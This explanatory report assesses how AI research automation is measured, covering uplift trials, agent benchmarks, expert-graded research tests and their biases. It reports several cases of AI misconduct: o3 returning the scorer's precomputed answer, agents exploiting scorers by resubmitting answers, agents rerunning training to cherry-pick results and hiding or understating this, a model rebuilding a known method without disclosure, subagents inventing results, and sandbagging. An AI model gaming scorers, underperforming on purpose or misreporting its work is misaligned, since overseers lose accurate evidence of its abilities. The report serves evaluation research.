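Work that passes an automatic scorer may still not be ready to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but couldn't easily be used as it was, because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. These were early-2025 agents, and newer ones may write cleaner code, but a scorer that checks only whether the code works would not detect the improvement.

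### Anthropic's training-speed task

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same optimization problem, which resembles RE-Bench's fine-tuning task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is strong evidence that Claude can now outperform people at this kind of task within a working day, though Anthropic doesn't say how much a person could speed up the code in a month.

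The 52x figure is the speedup of a program, not of a researcher or of AI research, and it depends on how slow the starting code was. If an engineer had already made that code 4 times as fast, Mythos Preview would have scored 13x for producing the same final program. AI companies have strong reasons to optimize the code for their largest training runs, so that code can probably be sped up much less.

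The practical value of each further speedup also shrinks. Suppose running this code takes up 30% of a project's time. By Amdahl's law, the person's 4x speedup of the code makes the whole project 1.29x as fast, and the agent's 52x speedup makes it 1.42x as fast. The agent's score is 13 times the person's, but the project takes only about 9% less time with the agent's code than with the person's.

Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, so Claude doesn't have to decide whether faster code is worth having. In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents more freedom. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and they proposed and ran all the experiments themselves. They were scored on a scale where 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers.

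Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic notes that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The experiment shows that automatic scoring can work for more than routine engineering, provided someone can define success in advance.

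### CoBench and real problems from inside a company

CoBench, a test Anthropic built from its own past problems, measures how often a model finds their root causes. OpenAI's success rates on staff requests also come from real work, but those requests change from month to month, while CoBench gives every model the same problems.

Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic associates a score of 85% with a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. Model 2 would have to eliminate about 60% of its remaining failures to reach that score. Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, as Axios reported in August, so most outsiders can't test it.

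Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. This keeps the test difficult, but it also puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each solve 70 of 100 problems, with unrelated strengths, and the tester removes 50 that A solves. A then solves 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%, while B should still solve about 70%. The real effect is probably much smaller, but some of Model 2's 8-point lead over Mythos Preview could come from this filter. The filter doesn't explain Model 2's larger lead over Mythos 5.

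The 85% mark is a judgment. Diagnosis is only one part of a researcher's job, so a model could find the cause of nearly every past failure and still choose poor experiments. Anthropic's staff had also managed to solve all the problems in the test. A high score would be a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it wouldn't establish that the model could do the research alone.

### Saturation and the search for harder tests

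A benchmark shows signs of saturation when several different models score near the top of its scale and, for time horizons, when the uncertainty intervals are very wide. Scores on SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce the results of published papers, rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months.

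A saturated test can still show that a model can do the tasks, but not that it falls short of a more demanding threshold, which is usually what a developer wants to establish before a release. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, says Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated and links this to the company's weaker confidence that the risk was low.

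Evaluators can add harder tasks, but models have been catching up quickly. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By March, it was testing a model near the limit of what the larger set could measure.

Human baselines also get more expensive as tasks get longer. If METR wanted three attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 64 hours, it would need 5,760 hours of skilled work. At the $150 an hour it paid developers in its first productivity trial, that would cost about $860,000. Each attempt would also take more than a week and a half of full-time work, during which a new model might come out.

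Several benchmarks from 2026 were designed to be closer to real research. *ARE-bench* (November) tests agents in real researchers' sessions and workspaces, which should be messier than purpose-built exercises. *PAPERBENCHX* (October) tests whether agents can reproduce science across disciplines. SWE-Together evaluates coding agents in interactive sessions with users, so a good score on it would be weaker evidence of autonomy than a good score on RE-Bench, where the agent gets no help.

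### Leaked answers and targeted training

A model can also score well because it has seen the answers in training. The risk is high for tests like SWE-bench, since the original bug fixes are public. A model that has seen the answers will tend to score higher on old tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty. If it solves 80% of the public tasks but only 55% of equally hard unpublished ones, part of its score on the public tasks comes from memory. METR keeps some of its tasks private and runs open-source models on them only through providers that don't retain the data.

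Keeping tasks private doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's longer tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, which AI companies were already training their models to do. This training makes a model better at such tasks, but the model's time horizon may then exaggerate how much it has improved at other work.

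The same post notes that when METR had only 14 tasks in the relevant range, solving one or two more could greatly increase an agent's estimated horizon. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose an agent solves half of the 14 tasks, its estimated horizon depends only on those tasks, and the slope is 0.6. One more success raises the horizon by about 39%, and two more nearly double it. With 31 tasks, the increases are about 16% and 35%.

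### Exploited and mistaken scorers

An agent can get a high score without doing the task. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it. Evaluators call this reward hacking. An implausibly good result is one sign of it, but a cheat that raises the score slightly may be visible only in the record of what the agent did.

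METR uses language models and keyword searches to find possible reward hacks in its runs, and several people then review the flagged runs. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes. If an agent seemed to succeed at half of 16-hour tasks, removing 16% of those successes would lower its success rate to 42%. If its log-odds of success fell by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, its 50% horizon would drop from 16 hours to about 11.

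Scorers also reject good work. Opus 4.5 with its best tools first scored 78% on the leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, the version that requires agents to install and run a paper's code themselves. After people checked the grading by hand, the score rose to 95.5%. The test has 45 papers, so the scorer had wrongly failed the agent on eight of them. Someone relying on the original score would have thought agents still had plenty of room to improve on the test.

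### Weak elicitation

The same leaderboard shows how much the tools matter. Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks with software written by the CORE-Bench team. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, submitted a version that ran the same model with Claude Code. It scored 78% before any correction for grading errors, and cost about $87 to run instead of more than $150. The first score had therefore mostly measured the limits of the tools.

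No single set of tools is best for every model. Opus 4.1 scored 42% with Claude Code and 51% with other software, though the gap could be chance, because these are single runs that differ by only four papers. An evaluator who tunes the tools for one model and reuses them for the next may mistake a poor fit between tools and model for a lack of ability.

A large jump in score after a change of tools or instructions is a sign of weak elicitation. Another sign is a score that is still rising when the budget runs out. An evaluator can test for this by running the agent with half, all and twice the budget. If it solves 30%, 40% and 50% of the tasks, the 40% is a lower bound on what it can do, and reporting it as the model's ability would be misleading.

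### Deliberate underperformance

Better tools may not help if a model can do the work but doesn't, a behavior evaluators call sandbagging. Anthropic's August report lists sandbagging on safety research among eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Mowshowitz expects developers to catch deliberate sandbagging over time. He is less confident they would catch a lack of motivation, which he thinks already affects models to some extent.

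An evaluator can look for sandbagging by giving a model the same tasks with different stated purposes. Suppose a model solves 40% of 200 coding tasks when the instructions describe them as work to make AI more capable, but only 25% when they are described as safety research. Because the tasks are the same, a lack of ability can't explain the gap. Chance is also an unlikely explanation with 200 tasks, though it could easily produce a gap of that size with only 20.

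Anyone who saw only the 25% figure would underestimate how well the model can do the work. The same mistake in a test of dangerous capabilities could lead a developer to leave out necessary safeguards. Running two versions of the same tasks takes fairly few resources, but comparing them would not reveal a model that underperformed equally on both.

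## Testing agents on open-ended research judged by experts

The designer of an automatically scored test decides in advance what the agent should aim for and how to measure its success. For the data-filtering project, the designer would supply two small models, a set of mathematics problems and an instruction to raise the score. Someone would already have decided that the filter is worth two weeks of work and that these problems are the right measure.

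A scoring program can confirm that a model trained on filtered data scored 3 points higher, but not that the filter made the model better. The gain could be luck, or the filter may have happened to keep data resembling the test. A scoring program also makes it easy for an agent to decide when to stop, because the agent can see after every change whether its score improved. In open-ended research, a researcher whose filter has no effect after three days has to decide whether the idea is wrong, the experiment was too small or the project isn't worth continuing.

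Some newer tests leave more of these decisions to the agent. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark of 25 research challenges that give agents 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, and the graders applied the standards they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The score is the share of points earned on a grading rubric. It doesn't measure how much of the work was usable, because a research plan can meet two thirds of the requirements and still not be worth following.

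### Letting conference reviewers decide

Conference reviewers already judge open-ended research, so some developers have sent them papers written by AI. In 2025, AI Scientist-v2 produced three manuscripts for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. That threshold was low, since the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, object to judging AI research by conference acceptance because reviewers are short of time and often not experts on the exact question. Generating papers also costs little, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, ten submissions would produce at least one 89% of the time.

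They propose a different test called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. These graders have spent months on the question, and the agent can't look up what they found.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and his colleagues tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, another leading conference. One was about whether researchers can split a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was about how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data, such as hospital records, has become less accurate because new data differ from the old. The alarm had to stay silent when the change in the data was harmless.

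Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. It had six days, $3,000 in model credits, a separate budget for GPUs, and full internet access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that was given only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable final draft.

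The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with code to reproduce every result. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about failures beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which was too pessimistic. The authors also found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas.

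The agents were also fairly honest. They dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. Five times, a subagent (a helper the main agent had started) invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

Even so, the authors rejected both papers. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1, the lowest possible score. The persona agent had picked five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "formal", for no clear reason. It measured each trait mainly by how many words typical of that trait the model used. Since the agent had trained the model on text full of such words, this measure could overstate how well the agent controlled the trait.

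The alarm agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, confirmed from his own experience that the particular signals it tried don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". A scoring program that checked each experiment would probably have missed that the conclusion went far beyond the results.

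Both agents also settled on an approach far too early. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but finished exploring after five. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never seriously changed direction in the more than 100 hours it had left. Both ended with over half of their model credits unspent.

Criticism didn't help the agents much. In fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, so this result doesn't show that AI can already recognize good research and only has trouble producing it.

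### What two rejections can establish

Two failures are weak evidence about how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors gave a median forecast of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had that chance and the results were independent, both would fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Even an agent that succeeded on half of such projects would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time.

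The study is better evidence of how agents fail. The same weaknesses appeared in both projects, and most recurred when the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for writing the paper. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) had also reported impatience and poor resource management in older models.

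Some of the failures may still come from the test. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing, so the study is a poor test of whether they know when to give up. OpenClaw's bug also forced 14 restarts in the alarm project and five in the other, and the agents lost some context each time. But the restarts may not explain the weak results, since the two papers were about equally weak and the repeat in Codex didn't use OpenClaw.

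The study also didn't test a human researcher under the same six-day limit. The original researchers had worked for months and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not the number. That is a good argument against just extending the deadline, but it doesn't show how well a person would have done under the same conditions.

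The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. I would worry more about these biases if the papers had been borderline. The team released the reviews, which give specific reasons for rejection that other experts can check, along with much of the underlying material.

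A more important limit is that people chose the research questions. A shadow evaluation therefore tests whether an agent can find a good approach to a question experts already consider worthwhile, but not whether the agent would have thought of the question.

### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which comes closer to automatic scoring but still requires a new idea. Agents had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that improves a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

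On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. But its technique made training much slower, and some of its gain came from outside the scope of the task. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both agents reported better results than their methods justified. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best one. If luck typically moves a score by 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own reruns at all. Both agents also made familiar techniques sound new,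 so people had to read the code and the records to learn what the agents had done.

Sol behaved better in the alarm project, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, possibly because only InnovationEval gave it a number to raise. That explanation is a guess based on one project of each kind, but the difference suggests that an agent's honesty in one test may not carry over to another.

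Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. None of the models matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

This complicates the shadow evaluation's finding that engineering was the agents' strength. Getting experiments to run is evidently easier than getting a delicate training method to work as well as it did for its inventors, even with the recipe available. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what Anthropic's models can do.

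### An open problem with a score

In Anthropic's April project on weak models supervising strong ones, agents closed 97% of the performance gap, while two researchers closed 23%. Anthropic calls it the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. The result conflicts less with the findings above than it seems to, because people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluation, these agents therefore always knew whether a change had helped.

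In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 try to train a small model to judge which of two chat responses people would prefer. The agents shared findings and code, and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. The researchers started each agent in a different direction, because agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas and got lower scores. This human contribution was small, but choosing a research direction is the kind of decision an open-ended test is meant to examine.

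The human result is a modest baseline. The two researchers spent their seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, whereas the agents could invent new ones. Assuming eight-hour days, the researchers worked about 112 hours in total, while the agents worked 800. At the $150 an hour that METR paid its developers, the researchers' time would have cost about $17,000, close to the agents' $18,000. So the agents achieved much more for similar money, at least on this measure.

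The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. An agent could change its answer to one question, resubmit, and see from the new score which answer was correct. On a set of mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they didn't need the weak model. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

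To check for real progress, Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best one worked on both mathematics and code, and the other worked only on mathematics. They then applied one of the more successful methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The model's score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they set the method up poorly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents worked with.

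The project is strong evidence that agents can search productively for new methods when success is easy to measure. It provides much less evidence about research where someone first has to work out what counts as success. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in safety research to move from having ideas to designing measures of success.

### Judging one decision at a time

Testing single decisions takes less effort and can still measure judgment, as Anthropic did with records of its researchers' sessions. Where the researcher had chosen a poor direction, an AI judge rated Mythos Preview's next step above the researcher's 64% of the time. Where the researcher's step was strong, the judge rated the models' steps higher only about 20% of the time.

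For comparison, suppose that every step is either good or bad, that the judge chooses at random between two steps of equal quality, and that a colleague as able as the researcher picks a good step 80% of the time. The judge would then prefer the colleague's step 90% of the time when the researcher had chosen badly and 40% of the time when the researcher had chosen well. The models fell well short of both figures.

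Real detours probably happen at harder moments, where a colleague would also do worse. Anthropic could check this by showing other researchers the same unfinished sessions and asking what they would do next. It could also include ordinary moments. If a tenth of all decisions were like the detours and the rest like the strong moves, the judge would prefer the model's step only about 24% of the time overall.

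The rise from 51% for Opus 4.5 to 64% for Mythos Preview is more useful, since both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that newer models are better at avoiding mistakes that people make. But a model could choose most individual steps well and still fail to detect, after three days, that the whole project needs restarting, which is roughly what went wrong in the shadow evaluation.

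### Designing an expert-graded test

A fair test of open-ended research needs questions whose answers no model has seen. InnovationEval shows how quickly such questions run out. Fresh questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so comparing this year's score with last year's can mislead. It is safer to run the old and new models on the same fresh questions.

The people who know most about an unpublished question are the researchers who worked on it, but they can't grade blind because they will recognize any paper that isn't theirs. One solution is to have another researcher attempt the question with the same time and computing budget as the AI, put both papers into the same format, and ask the original researchers to grade them without knowing which is which. This would also supply the human comparison that the shadow evaluation lacked. Graders might still recognize an AI's writing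 style, so the assessor should ask them to guess whether a human or the AI wrote each paper, and should report how often they were right.

Several people should grade each paper independently, because experts disagree a lot. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Together, these figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that chose a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so agreement of 75% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

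kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same experiments attributed half of the variation in review scores to the reviewers' subjective opinions. If those opinions are independent, the paper itself accounts for *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) of the variation in the average of *n* reviewers' scores, which is 50% for one reviewer and 75% for three. Adding reviewers doesn't remove a bias they share, such as a dislike of AI-written papers.

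The number of projects needed depends on what the assessor wants to show. One carefully checked success proves that an agent can sometimes do such research, but it takes many failures to show that it rarely can. An agent that succeeds on a share *r* of projects will fail *n* in a row with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. If the assessor sees *n* straight failures and this probability is below 5%, they can rule out that success rate with 95% confidence. The costs below assume $3,000 in model credits per project and three graders who each spend two days at $150 an hour. They exclude computing for experiments.

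| Success rate to rule out | Projects that must all fail | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | $51,000 |
| 30% or more | 9 | $92,000 |
| 20% or more | 14 | $143,000 |
| 10% or more | 29 | $296,000 |

Grading accounts for about 70% of these totals, and finding 87 qualified graders for the last row could be harder than paying them. The projects would also have to cover the kinds of research the assessor cares about, since 29 failures on questions about personas would be weak evidence of whether an agent can design a training run.

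AI reviewers could reduce the experts' work by screening out hopeless papers, but an assessor would first have to check that they can recognize good ones. The assessor could mix strong unpublished human papers in with the agents' drafts and count how many of the human papers the AI reviewers reject.

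## Comparing the evidence: cost, delay and what each result shows

An autonomy test with 29 expert-graded projects would cost about $296,000, four times what METR paid the developers in its first productivity trial. This casts some doubt on the common claim that uplift is harder and slower to measure than autonomy. The table compares the main methods, with one example study for each where possible. Most of the costs include only payments to people or charges for models, so the comparisons are rough.

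| Method | Cost | Time to a result | Control group | Access needed | Who can repeat it | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on people's own tasks | $74,000 for 246 tasks | About five months | Yes | Willing participants | Outsiders, with new people and tasks | Too low if people withhold tasks |
| Trial on set tasks | 50 sessions of up to three hours | About a week of sessions, plus analysis | Yes | Willing participants | Outsiders | Either way, if the tasks are untypical |
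| Survey | $49,000 for 349 outsiders, much less for a company's own staff | Three months for outsiders, a week for staff | No | People's time | Outsiders or the company | Probably too high |
| Telemetry | Mostly staff time | Days | Needed to show cause, but usually missing | Company records | The company | Too high if it counts activity |
| Capability trend | Two and a half staff for eleven weeks | Four to ten months after the pace doubles | No, but needs an estimate of progress without AI | Scores, ideally for unreleased models | Outsiders, for released models | Either way |
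| Automatically scored agent test | $87 for one run of CORE-Bench Hard | One to two weeks | No | The model and the tasks | Anyone with both | Too high for real work, too low with weak tools |
| Expert-graded agent test | $51,000 for five projects | Six days of agent work, plus grading | No | Unpublished questions and their authors | Outsiders, with fresh questions | Too low if graders distrust AI |

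Uplift is harder to measure credibly than whether AI can do research alone. The cheap methods use guesses or records without a control group, and the trials usually need people to agree to do some work without AI. Even a good estimate of uplift doesn't show how much faster AI itself will improve. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026), from the American policy think tank IFP, finds empirical support for rapid progress toward automated AI research, but says the resulting acceleration is less well understood.

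Measuring uplift isn't always slower than testing whether agents can do research alone. A company can survey its staff in a week, and agent tests are much faster only when someone has already built them.

### A trial starts again with every model

METR's second trial took about six months from start to publication. At the rate time horizons have been growing, the best models could complete tasks about 2.7 times as long by the end as at the start. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same month METR published its results, and Mythos Preview two months later. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) estimates that the gain between those two models would previously have taken about six months.

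Trials that compare two models also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 on September 1, before METR reported its pilot with Fable 5.

Developers can often publish benchmark results on the day they announce a model. The system card for Mythos Preview came out on April 7 and included scores on research tasks that Anthropic had also given to earlier models. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 already included findings from outside testing by METR.

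Results that come quickly aren't necessarily precise, however. *Section 2*, which summarizes part of the Mythos Preview card, lists results for three models on five tasks. On the kernel task, Opus 4.5 achieved a speedup of 252x, Opus 4.6 190x and Mythos Preview 399x. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on three of the five tasks, although it was generally the stronger model.

The same model may also get a different score at another laboratory. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least computing resources. Benchmarks also need upkeep, because some tasks are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. If no correct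 solution could pass a broken task, a model that scored 63% would have solved 90% of the working tasks.

A benchmark is cheap to reuse. Running METR's first trial for ten successive models would cost about $740,000 in pay. At the same hourly rate, the human attempts for RE-Bench would cost about $85,000, and an evaluator could compare all ten models with the same set of attempts.

### Autonomy tests are losing their advantage

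That advantage shrinks if a benchmark is useful for only a few models. If a set of 64-hour tasks became too easy after three model releases, the $860,000 for human baselines would come to almost $290,000 per model, nearly four times the pay in METR's first trial.

Expert grading has a similar problem because it needs fresh questions. It can also fall behind new releases, as happened with Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

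The number of tasks an uplift trial needs has probably fallen. Detecting a halving of task time would take about 25 tasks, which would cost only $7,500 in pay. Recruitment is now the main obstacle, and a larger budget would only partly solve it.

Autonomy is much quicker to measure than uplift when a suitable automatic test exists. But for long or open-ended research, measuring autonomy can take as long as measuring uplift and cost more.

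### An agent that passed the tests but didn't finish the job

Results for uplift and autonomy can also seem to contradict each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. It was one of the main models in a METR trial where many tasks were about that long, yet AI slowed the participants down. In August 2025, METR tried to explain this by having an agent work alone on 18 tasks from two of the trial's repositories.

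Fifteen of the tasks came from stdlib-js, which has 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, which has 100,000. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average. METR chose only tasks for which the original developer had written tests, so that it could grade the agent's code automatically. The agent hadn't seen these tests. For 15 of the 18 tasks, METR staff also read one randomly chosen attempt and judged whether the project could accept the code as it was. They didn't have time to review the other three, and they excluded attempts where the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

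The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points, which is roughly what one would expect from its time horizon. But METR's staff read 15 of the attempts and found none fit to merge, including the four that had passed every test. With a sample this small, the true share of attempts fit to merge could still be as high as 18%.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make the agent's code acceptable. For code that passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, or about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task.

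The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem: wrong core behavior, too few tests, poor documentation, bad formatting and other flaws in code quality. Every attempt had at least three of them. One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version passed the original developer's thorough tests, but it was wordier than the human version, included unnecessary checks, and lacked adequate tests and documentation of its own. METR estimated that it would take 15 minutes to fix.

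These repair times are rough estimates. METR's staff compared the agent's code with the finished human version, and didn't time anyone making the repairs. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and the agent had only basic tools. METR didn't consider the result an upper limit on what agents could do at the time, and it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

### How a good score can go with a slowdown

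METR's figures show how an agent can do fairly well alone and still slow down its users. One of these tasks takes a developer about 78 minutes by hand. If repairing the agent's code takes 42 minutes, the agent saves time only if everything else takes less than 36 minutes.

Suppose the developer spends 10 minutes describing the task, 10 waiting, and 25 reading and testing the code. Repairs bring the total to 87 minutes, 12% longer than by hand. If the code passes the tests and needs only 26 minutes of repair, the total is 71 minutes, 9% less than by hand. A test of the agent alone leaves out the 45 minutes before repairs start, and it scores the code as a full success even though it still needs 26 minutes of work.

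An automatic score can also understate how useful an agent is. If the agent's code fails one test because of a mistake that takes five minutes to fix, the agent scores zero on the task, even though the developer finishes in 50 minutes instead of 78.

METR suggested that its result partly explains the slowdown. It didn't time developers working with this agent, so it couldn't show how much of the slowdown came from repairing AI code.

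### Reading uplift and autonomy results together

Suppose an assessor has an uplift trial and an agent test for the same model.

If autonomy is high but uplift is low, the model can do the tested tasks, but something keeps people from benefiting. Its work may need a lot of repair, or the company may require so much checking that the model saves little time. The assessor should ask experts to review a sample of the work that passed, then repeat the trial with less required checking. Low uplift isn't reassuring if the company could quickly raise it by changing its rules.

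When a model shows low autonomy but high uplift, people still have to be involved, but research may already be speeding up. The failed agent test therefore doesn't show that the model is far from every threshold in a safety policy. The assessor needs to find out how much of the researchers' job has become faster, and whether the company's models are improving faster too. Repeating the agent test with better tools is also worthwhile, because users may be supplying something simple, such as a missing file or a reminder to check the data, that software could supply instead.

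High results on both measures are the strongest evidence that AI can take over research work, but both may come from the same narrow kind of task, such as reproducing published results in Nadgir and colleagues' trial. Expert-graded projects would show whether the agent can do more open-ended work. To learn whether progress has accelerated, the assessor would also need the trend in capabilities and records of staff and computing power.

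**If both results are low**, the model is probably not close to transforming research, unless the same problem lowered both, such as poor tools, a small computing budget or the model deliberately underperforming. The assessor should repeat both measurements with better tools and a larger budget, and again when the next major model arrives.

### Ruling a capability in or out

A few carefully checked successes can show that a model has a capability. To establish that it lacks the capability, an assessor has to show that the model would still fail with good tools, enough computing power and a fair range of tasks. So when a company wants to use a low score as evidence of safety, that score needs more scrutiny than a high one would.

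The direction of the bias affects what an uplift result shows. If a policy sets a threshold at a twofold gain in productivity, and participants in a trial withhold the tasks where AI helps most, a result of 2.5x is good evidence that the gain has passed the threshold, but a result of 1.2x is weak evidence that it hasn't. In a survey whose respondents overstate their gains, 1.2x is good evidence that the gain is below the threshold, while 2.5x is weak evidence that it has passed it.

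A test result can also fail to rule out a capability without showing that the model has it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had scored 0.613 on a suite of research tasks. The suite's designer judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Because a score slightly above 0.6 didn't establish equivalence, Anthropic needed other evidence and turned to the survey of 16 staff.

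Two months later, according to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview exceeded the best human performance on every task in Anthropic's automated suite. Anthropic still judged that the model couldn't replace its researchers, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

### When people only set the direction

In its February report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, which it used as an early proxy for research in other fields. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion but disputed the reasoning, because it was uncertain whether the lack of full automation was enough to make the risk low.

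METR's counterexample is a company where AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyzes the results, while people choose the overall research direction. Research at such a company wouldn't be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously.

For example, in the ten-day project to test a data filter, the researcher's share would fall to two days if AI did everything except deciding which projects to run and designing them. She could then direct five times as many projects. If she only decided which projects to run, her share would fall to half a day, and she could direct 20 times as many.

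With a labor exponent of 0.4 and the same computers, five times the labor would make methods improve about 1.9 times as fast, and twenty times the labor would make them improve about 3.3 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. So AI could double the overall pace even if a person still chose every project.

This calculation assumes that checking the agents' work takes no extra time, that the company has 20 times as many ideas worth testing, and that labor can replace computing power fairly well. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 instead of 1, 20 times the labor raises research output only about 1.6 times. METR's example therefore shows that research could accelerate dramatically without full automation, but not that such an acceleration is near.

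METR's example is an extreme version of how people already divide work with coding agents. Anthropic analyzed Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. However, most of these sessions had nothing to do with AI research, and the percentages don't measure how much of the work people did.

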